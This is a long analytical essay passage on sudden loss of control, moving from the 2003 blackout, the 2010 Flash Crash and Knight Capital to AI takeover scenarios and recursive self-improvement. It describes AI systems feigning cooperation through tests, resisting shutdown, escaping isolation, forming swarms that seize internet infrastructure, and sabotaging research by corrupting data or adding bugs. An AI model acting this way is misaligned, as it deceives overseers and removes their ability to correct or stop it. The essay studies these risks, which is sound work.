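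After 4:05:57 nobody could have intervened by hand. Only nine seconds passed between the first failures in Michigan and the separation of the Northeast, too little time for one control room to telephone another. The Sammis-Star line hadn't touched a tree. Its relay, a device that disconnects a line to protect it from damage, reacted to the overload and low voltage as if they were a short circuit. Other relays across the region did the same. Disconnecting each line protected it but shifted its power onto neighbouring lines, which is the kind of interaction between safety devices that Perrow had in mind.

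The cascade stopped by itself once the grid had broken into pockets that either balanced their own supply and demand or went dark. People regained control slowly. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force estimated the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion.

The Task Force blamed poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, untrimmed trees and weak support from the regional bodies meant to oversee the grid. It concluded that the blackout was preventable and recommended making reliability rules compulsory, with penalties. The US Congress did so in a 2005 law. Perrow might have answered that an investigator can always find a preventable cause afterwards, and that the next accident will combine different ones. Still, trimming trees is cheap, and the blackout is stronger evidence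 that cascades are hard to stop than that they are inevitable.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investors were already nervous about Greek debt when a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

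The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the same company had used human traders as well as programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

The program's rule allowed a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed those same contracts back and forth until volume reached 100,000, the program would sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had appeared. Something like this happened between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their own holdings. The price fell 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds.

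Here the sensing and deciding parts of the loop were both at fault. The program measured trading volume, which is a poor guide to how many people are willing to buy, and its rule left out the price, the one number that would have shown something was wrong. Nobody at the fund company had to approve each sale, so human judgment could not make up for these faults.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. IFM (2011), a financial training institute, explained that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. Buyers' orders built up in those five seconds, which was too little time for most people to understand what was happening. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the program went on selling until about 2:51.

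The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff had to work out whether the prices were errors or reflected a catastrophe they hadn't heard about, and many firms withdrew. With so few firms still trading, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 pm, and the exchanges later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

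Pausing the whole market at once helped, while separate pauses by many firms took buyers out of it. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but hadn't caused it. It recommended short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, so that traders would have to offer prices together instead of rushing to sell before one another.

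In the following weeks the SEC introduced "circuit breakers" for individual shares in the S&P 500, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. Exchanges later replaced them with limits on how far a price could move before a pause. On August 24, 2015, exchanges halted trading more than a thousand times, and the halts made it harder for traders to value funds that held many shares. Encyclopedia.pub describes the rules as inadequate that day because the prices of many such funds diverged from the value of their holdings.

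Another possible cause came to light five years later, in 2015, when American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from home in London, with placing thousands of E-Mini orders that he planned to cancel, in order to move the price. He pleaded guilty to two of the 22 counts, though economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Regulators had a record of every trade, yet their long account of the crash did not mention him, which supports Perrow's claim that such interactions are hard to see.

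### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost control of its software on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, and they didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop at the right time. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

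From about 8:01 am, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to fill 212 small customer orders repeatedly. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and was left with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

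Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. To fix the problem, the staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight regained control only when it stopped sending orders altogether.

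Someone at Knight Capital with a plan could have ended the event in a minute or two by disconnecting the system from the market. The loss of control was sudden because Knight responded slowly, since nobody had decided in advance when to disconnect. The SEC thought that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' risk controls, and it merged with another firm the following year. Exchanges later offered "kill switches" that cut off a firm whose orders pass a preset limit.

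### A system that chooses its moment

Knight Capital's servers did nothing to stop staff from switching them off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describe a sudden loss of control in which an AI system would resist being switched off.

The scenario begins with an AI system gaining a large lead in ability over people and other AI systems. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Both writers thought it could arise quickly if AI improved itself. The system has a goal its makers didn't intend, and it understands that they would switch it off or retrain it if they found out. So while it is weak, cooperating serves its goal best. Once it is strong enough that resistance would fail, it acts. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous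 turn".

An AI system could resist human control without hating people, because almost any goal is harder to reach after being switched off. Yudkowsky has long argued that there would be no war, since a system far more capable than people would not reveal itself until it had won. In a 2008 essay, he described how such a system might e-mail DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, persuade someone to mix the products, and so acquire its own tiny machines. He meant to show how fast this could happen, not to predict it, and many scientists doubt that the chemistry would work so neatly.

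A system's good behaviour might be misleading. Suppose that a system values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 30 and a failed attempt at 0. It gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. At 5 percent or 29 percent, it behaves exactly like a system that has no wish to take over.

Suppose also that the developers think there is a 20 percent chance that their system is of this kind, and that such a system would pass their tests 95 percent of the time. A safe system always passes. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 20 percent to about 19 percent, because 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.80) ≈ 0.19. Even careful tests are almost useless unless the developers can find out what the system would do if it thought it could win.

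By the same arithmetic, people might get warnings. If the developers are about to replace the system, continued cooperation may be worth only 5 to it, and it then does better by attempting a takeover at a 6 percent chance of success. Most such attempts would fail, and people would see them. A takeover without earlier failures requires systems that are patient, good at judging their chances and able to keep pretending to cooperate through every test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 had none of these traits.

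The timing of an ordinary accident doesn't depend on how weak the defenders are, except when their own mistakes help cause it. An AI system that chose when to act could wait for a holiday, or until people depended on it too much to switch it off. It could also obstruct recovery. After the 2003 blackout, crews could restart power stations because nothing was trying to stop them. The trading pause in the Flash Crash worked because traders wanted prices to return to normal when trading resumed. An AI system that knew about such a pause could plan for it.

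Yoshua Bengio explains how this could happen in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* He writes that a system may conclude that "it must not be turned off" if it is to reach its goal, which would bring it into conflict with anyone who tried to turn it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not at a sufficient level. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the report's expert panel called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". However, the panel finished its work before that summer's incidents.

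### Amodei's warning about a swarm

The best-known recent warning of a sudden loss of control, which doesn't involve superintelligence, comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026). It attributes the Hugging Face break-in to a "fanatically devoted collective" of AI agents. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under one party's control), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

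His forecast applied only if the swarm was more capable than the one in July but about as badly misaligned, AI kept improving as quickly as it had been, and safeguards failed to keep up. He expected the scale of possible damage to keep growing after that. The forecast was part of his case for the slowdown that the heads of the leading companies called for that month. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, reports that within hours, Sam Altman endorsed slowing down, but the part of Altman's message quoted there doesn't mention the internet.

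Security professionals quickly objected. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies that taking over all of it is nearly impossible. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Others replied that a swarm wouldn't need to take over all of it. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that agents could do worldwide damage by breaking into a few companies whose software is used everywhere.

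Earlier attacks offer some support to both sides. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, at first doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds and infected most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, too fast for any human defender to keep up. But it could infect only machines running one flawed piece of Microsoft software, so it reached roughly 75,000 machines rather than the whole internet, and restarting a machine removed it. A swarm that could find new flaws would not be limited in this way, and the word "persistent" in Amodei's warning means that restarting wouldn't be enough to remove it.

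The largest practical obstacle may be computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs very little to run, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs a model and expensive hardware. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can monitor them and cut them off. If they use a model with public weights, somebody still has to pay for the computers.

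Lee is right about the agents themselves, but they might not need to run on the machines they hijack. A few thousand agents in a data centre could look for flaws and write ordinary malware, which would need little computing power and run on millions of home routers. Researchers at the company Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread without anyone clicking on anything. Cutting off the agents would stop the attack from adapting, but leave defenders with a very large conventional botnet, a kind of threat they have dealt with before, though slowly.

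Defenders also have AI. Several companies now have models of roughly similar ability, so a swarm that escaped from one of them would probably face comparable systems working for its victims, which could also find and repair flaws. This is also a serious problem for the Yudkowsky and Bostrom scenario, which requires one system to be far ahead of the rest. They would answer that a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI were improving quickly enough. But AI defenders can match an attacker's speed only if people let them act without approval, so people would be giving up control to one set of systems to keep it from another.

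Rival systems might also cooperate. Franzen reports that about 1,200 agents in the July incident found a way to communicate although their testers had meant to isolate them. This is worrying, but the agents came from one company and were working on the same kind of test, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an attacker's agents would cooperate with a defender's.

An AI system that took over the entire internet would still not have power stations, chip factories or people to repair them. It would depend on the economy it had damaged, which is a good reason to doubt that it could go straight from running a botnet to ruling the world. Yudkowsky replies that a capable system would foresee this and gain control of some physical resources before acting, by paying, deceiving or blackmailing people if necessary. But secret preparations that take years give people more time to notice them,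 so physical bottlenecks make a sudden loss of control less likely without ruling it out. They do little to limit a swarm whose only goal is to cause damage, or one that causes it by accident.

Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent disasters without showing how they would happen. Past cyberattacks give him some support. NotPetya, probably the most expensive so far, spread in 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. The shipping company Maersk, one of its victims, rebuilt its computer network in about ten days. Damage of $200 billion would be twenty times as much, and Amodei did not explain step by step how a swarm would cause it. The agents he was extrapolating from were also running with some of their safety filters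 switched off for a hacking test.

Past attackers, however, had a limited number of skilled people and usually some reason to hold back. The Russian military hackers who made NotPetya, for example, were mainly targeting Ukraine. A swarm's size depends on computing power, and a misaligned swarm might not have a main target. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that a swarm doesn't have to be perfect, because thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could do a lot of harm. The switched-off filters matter less than they seem to, because companies will keep testing their most capable models this way, and models could escape during those tests.

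The Straits Times notes that many people dismiss such warnings as marketing, or as an attempt to get rules that favor the leading companies. Amodei does benefit from being seen as the careful one, but he also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access, which would be unusual if the warnings were only marketing. His motives don't determine whether he is right. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so as of December 2026 events cannot have proved him wrong.

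Even a swarm that did far less than he described could stay ahead of human defenders for a few days, and the exchanges' experience suggests preparing a way to stop it in advance. Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to be able to turn their models off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company could obey within minutes if the swarm were running on its own computers, but it could not switch off agents that had already copied themselves to stolen machines.

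## Would AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

Amodei's swarm and the takeover that Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe both become more likely if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. People often compare this process, called recursive self-improvement, to a nuclear chain reaction, which can also die out. Recursive self-improvement would slow down if each improvement took longer to find than the last.

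### From Good to "foom"

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Turing, gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

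Good showed that such a machine could design a better one, but not how much better it would be or how long the next step would take. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor needs two years for the next 10 percent, and the one after that needs four. If the time kept doubling, machines would go on improving machines forever, but progress would keep slowing down.

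In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether AI that improves AI would keep speeding up. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could go from unremarkable to overwhelming in weeks or even hours, a scenario that became known as "foom". He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stand in 1942. The team stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer, and the reaction kept dying out until each neutron produced, on average, slightly more than one new neutron (about 1.0006). The reaction then doubled roughly every two minutes.

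Hanson replied with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for money to build tools that improve one another and plans to keep them for itself. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had a similar plan in the 1960s. His laboratory invented the mouse, but the laboratory never outgrew the rest of the computer industry. Hanson thought most progress comes from many small innovations that spread between organisations, so he expected better AI to speed up the whole economy rather than one project.

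General learning methods have beaten hand-collected knowledge, as Yudkowsky expected. But the most capable AI came from enormous data centres rather than small projects, and several companies have models of roughly similar ability, which fits Hanson's view better. In 2008, neither of them could measure how much an improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work that AI can do on a given set of computers. If it doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort since the field began doubles.

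Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Let S be software efficiency and K the total effort so far, in units that make S = K^r for a constant r. AI researchers supply effort in proportion to S, so total effort grows at the rate dK/dt = K^r. Doubling S requires multiplying K by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

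If r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much work as the last, but the researchers are only twice as productive, so the doubling takes about 35 percent longer. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs only about 1.8 times as much work and takes about 11 percent less time. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much work, so every doubling takes equally long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

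| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second doubling** | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| **Fifth doubling** | 19.7 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| **Tenth doubling** | 87 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| **All ten together** | about 27 years | 5 years | about 3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. A modest difference in r determines whether that takes a generation or happens faster than many governments can pass and enforce a law.

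When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so the doubling times have a finite sum. With r at 1.2, they add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency.

### Where the curve has to bend

Real software can't become infinitely efficient. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, and any useful answer takes some operations, so efficiency has a ceiling, although nobody knows where it is. With r at 1.2, a doubling takes less than a week only after 29 doublings, when software is more than 500 million times as efficient as it was at the start. By comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is fewer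 than ten doublings.

The returns would probably fall well before software reached its ceiling, because researchers tend to use up the easier ideas first. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models a field in which progress gets harder as it nears the limit of its current methods. In this model, self-improvement can speed up for a while and then slow down, unless somebody finds a new method that extends the limit.

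Burtsev describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how quickly that research gets harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they fade. In the simple model above, the reproduction number equals r, but it is lower than r if only part of each improvement feeds back into research. For example, if r is 1.2 but a 10 percent improvement in software adds only 7 percent to research effort, the reproduction number is about 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, and progress slows.

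The length of a development cycle also limits the speed. A company has to train and test a new model before it can use it for research, and adding AI researchers does little to shorten a training run. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.2 and a cycle lasts four months. The effect of an extra improvement then grows by at most 20 percent every four months, so it takes at least 15 months to double, however many researchers the company runs. With a cycle of one month, it could double in less than four months. A similar delay slowed the reaction in Fermi's reactor. A small share of the neutrons came out seconds late, and without that delay the reaction would have doubled too quickly for anyone to control.

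These limits rule out an infinite explosion but still allow a large burst. With r at 1.2 and no delays, software would become 32 times as efficient in the first two years, long before the calculated growth became infinite.

### What r is likely to be

High returns to research aren't enough to cause a runaway, as the history of computer chips shows. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling the density of transistors had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had doubled about four times while density doubled about twenty times, so r was roughly 5. Progress in chips stayed steady because people did most of the research, and better chips didn't create more chip designers. A runaway needs both r above 1 and AI systems that do nearly all the research.

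*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, examined past progress in AI software. It concluded that if AI did the research, its growing productivity could outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, even without more chips. In a later paper that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling of efficiency takes almost three times as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 40 percent less time. It is therefore uncertain whether progress would speed up or slow down.

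Such estimates may also be too high, because AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computing power at the same time. Suppose both doubled and software efficiency doubled 1.2 times. If half of that progress came from the extra computing power, doubling the researchers alone would have produced only 0.6 doublings. Whether AI researchers could drive an explosion on a fixed number of chips would depend on the lower figure.

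Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, estimated the threshold differently, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since companies introduced coding agents, which write and run code on their own. The leading models have gained about 14 points a year. At that rate, 9 percent per point compounds to a little more than a threefold gain in productivity each year, and 15 percent to about sevenfold.

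Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the effect has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The 9 percent figure relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which are often too high. But the calculation counts only the gains from AI doing more research work, not any gains from AI choosing better experiments.

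One company's reproduction number could also be misleading. Burtsev shows that improvements passing between laboratories can push a whole industry over the threshold even if every laboratory is below it. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's improvements. The combined figure is 1.1, which is above the threshold. This result combines the spread of innovations between organisations that Hanson described with the runaway that Yudkowsky expected.

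### Whether scarce chips would stop it

AI research requires both ideas and experiments, and experiments take computing power. If careful thinking can replace experiments, a company with a million AI researchers would progress much faster than one with a thousand. If it can't, most of the million would be waiting for computing power.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power in AI research. The baseline estimate suggests that it can do so fairly easily, so scarce chips might not stop an acceleration. A second estimate, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, finds that labour can replace almost none of the computing power. The measures of computing and wages were rough, so neither result is strong evidence. Which estimate is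 closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can learn how a large model will behave from experiments on small ones.

Eth and Davidson thought AI researchers might find ways around the shortage, such as running smaller experiments. More efficient software would help too, because a company could run more experiments of a given size on the same chips. But it would help less if each generation of models needed larger experiments than the last.

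Researchers at OpenAI seem to find computing power harder to replace than people. The company asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. The answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that chips would limit research more than staff would once agents did most of the work. OpenAI also thinks computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks diminish, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

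### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers with good judgment about experiments, which people in the field call taste, need less computing power because they waste fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight problems typical of AI research, such as choosing the text on which to train a model. The AI model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard.

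Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, needed less than half as much computing time as the best experts to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as efficient. Because there were so few problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

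Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the final scores. Measured against the experts' results, the scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026. The models got much quicker at reaching a good result, but their best results improved far more slowly. An AI company would benefit from both, but it can't build a better model just by reaching known results faster.

None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined from 18 models used an invented component, meaning one that didn't already exist in published research. The human experts' solutions contained none either, and 92 percent of them used existing methods or combined them. The test therefore doesn't show that people are still better at having new ideas. It gave everyone a fixed problem and a limited time, which may not be enough for invention.

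It also gave them a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The experts had been able to use the rule. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance.

The test doesn't measure how well a model chooses which problem to work on. Anthropic studied a related ability with TASTE, a test in which models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on about 60 percent of the pairs, when guessing would give 50. Researchers themselves agreed with those judgments an estimated 77 percent of the time.

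Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the research group AI Futures Project. The model's estimated chance that better taste alone would make research speed up faster and faster rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes taste improves as quickly on huge training runs as on one chip.

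In a second calculation, they added the gains from taste to the model of Cunningham and colleagues. If AI ran the whole laboratory, progress would sustain itself under most of that model's assumptions. If a third of the research budget still paid for people, it would do so only under the more optimistic assumptions. Whether progress sustains itself therefore depends on both how much of the research AI does and how well it does it.

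### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, gives the most detailed figures. In October its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

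These are success rates on the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't show what share of all research AI can do. OpenAI also warned that its staff might have changed which tasks they delegate. If researchers learned to delegate only suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If researchers started delegating harder tasks, the rate would understate the agents' progress.

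Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier in 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code without considering their quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI made them about four times as productive, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

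Anthropic also tests each new model on how much it can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is strong evidence that AI is better than people at this kind of work, where the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean AI could make real training runs 52 times as fast.

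To test models' judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was rated better 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

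The work people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 80 percent of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the other 20 percent at their old speed, the laboratory would be only five times as fast. At 95 percent, it would be twenty times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company can get around this bottleneck by letting AI review the code too, but then people check less of what the AI does.

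People still come up with most of the important ideas, but this may be starting to change. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. The researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

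So far, a large increase in AI labour has come with only a modest increase in the speed of progress. OpenAI's agents did about 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. But the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, has measured a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. This comparison is rough, because the periods differ and models trained with the help of October's agents may not be out yet. Still, it suggests that much of the extra work either isn't very valuable or is waiting for people and chips.

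Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks there is a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even if he is right, the successor might take longer to produce the next model than people would have taken. A runaway requires both full automation and an r above 1.

### Would AI refuse to build its successor?

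Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questioned in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) whether AI systems would do this research at all. People usually fear superintelligence because a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. Salib argues that an AI system building a more capable successor would face the same danger, and that if it can recognise the danger, it has a reason to stop. He says that words such as "fear" can be metaphors here, because the system only has to behave as if it were afraid.

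The system may not avoid this danger by trying to pass its goals on to a successor, because AI systems don't always learn the goals that their training rewards. Salib imagines a system that people reward for making paper clips and that comes to value bending metal, because that is how it earned the reward. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips in a mould is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first system's values it wastes metal that could have been bent. The first system also can't copy its real goal directly, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

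Salib thinks AI will probably learn to recognise this danger first, then gain the ability to improve itself, and only later learn how to align a successor. Between those last two steps, it could improve itself but would choose not to. Most people who have seen a *Terminator* film can recognise the danger, but very few people can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will pause once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

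There is little sign of such a pause. AI models can explain the danger, yet they still write most of Anthropic's code and design experiments for training better models. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems in TasteVal but worked on the other seven, which were also AI research. However, Salib was writing about systems that pursue their own goals and have some say in what happens, while today's models mostly do what people ask. These results therefore weaken his prediction about timing more than his argument.

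The argument is also weak because many improvements don't create a successor with new goals. If a system rewrites the software it runs on so that the same model needs half as many chips, it can do twice as much work and keep its goals. Salib argues that if a system copies itself, each copy might care only about its own output and so compete with the others. But the 1,200 or so OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in July seem to have worked together.

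A system might also help build its successor because refusing would achieve little. Suppose it values a successor that shares its goals at 100, one that doesn't at 0, and staying in use itself at 50. It should help only if it thinks the successor has a better than even chance of sharing its goals. But AI companies regularly replace their models. If people would soon build the successor without its help, refusing may be worth only 10, and a chance of just over 10 percent is enough to make helping worthwhile. The same reasoning leads people in AI companies to keep building systems that worry them.

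Salib answers that AI systems might cooperate better than people do, for instance by letting one another inspect their code. This would work only if they could understand what they were inspecting, which he admits may be hard. He also suggests that they might corrupt data, add bugs to code or produce false results to stop people from building better AI. That might slow AI progress, but it would be an active loss of control, because people could no longer trust the systems doing their research.

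## When would self-improving AI become impossible to correct?

AI research could speed up for years and still leave people time to correct problems. They run out of time if a harmful process outgrows their ability to deal with it before they respond. They can also lose control without rapid growth if they don't understand a system, can't judge its work or depend on it too much to turn it off.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), Norbert Wiener warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete. Anyone who starts such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He added that people might come to understand a machine too late for their criticism to matter.

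### Doubling time and response time

If a process doubles every d days and people need t days to correct it, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in that time. People lose control if this factor exceeds their safety margin, which is how many times bigger the process can get before they can no longer correct it.

Suppose 100 unauthorised copies of an AI agent are running on other people's computers, and defenders can remove up to 10,000. Their safety margin is 100, because the number of copies could grow 100-fold before exceeding that limit. Suppose they also need 14 days to respond. If the copies double every four months, there will be about 108 by then, because 2^(14/122) is about 1.08. If the copies double every day, there will be 100 × 2^14, or more than 1.6 million. The table shows by what factor a process grows before people correct it.

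| Doubling time | Response in 1 day | Response in 14 days | Response in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four months** | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.7 |
| **One month** | 1.02 | 1.4 | 8 |
| **One week** | 1.1 | 4 | about 7,400 |
| **One day** | 2 | 16,384 | about 10²⁷ |

Self-copying software could not grow 10²⁷-fold, because it would run out of computers first. The Slammer worm doubled every few seconds but stopped at about 75,000 machines. If a process reaches its limit before it exceeds the safety margin, people keep control however fast it grows.

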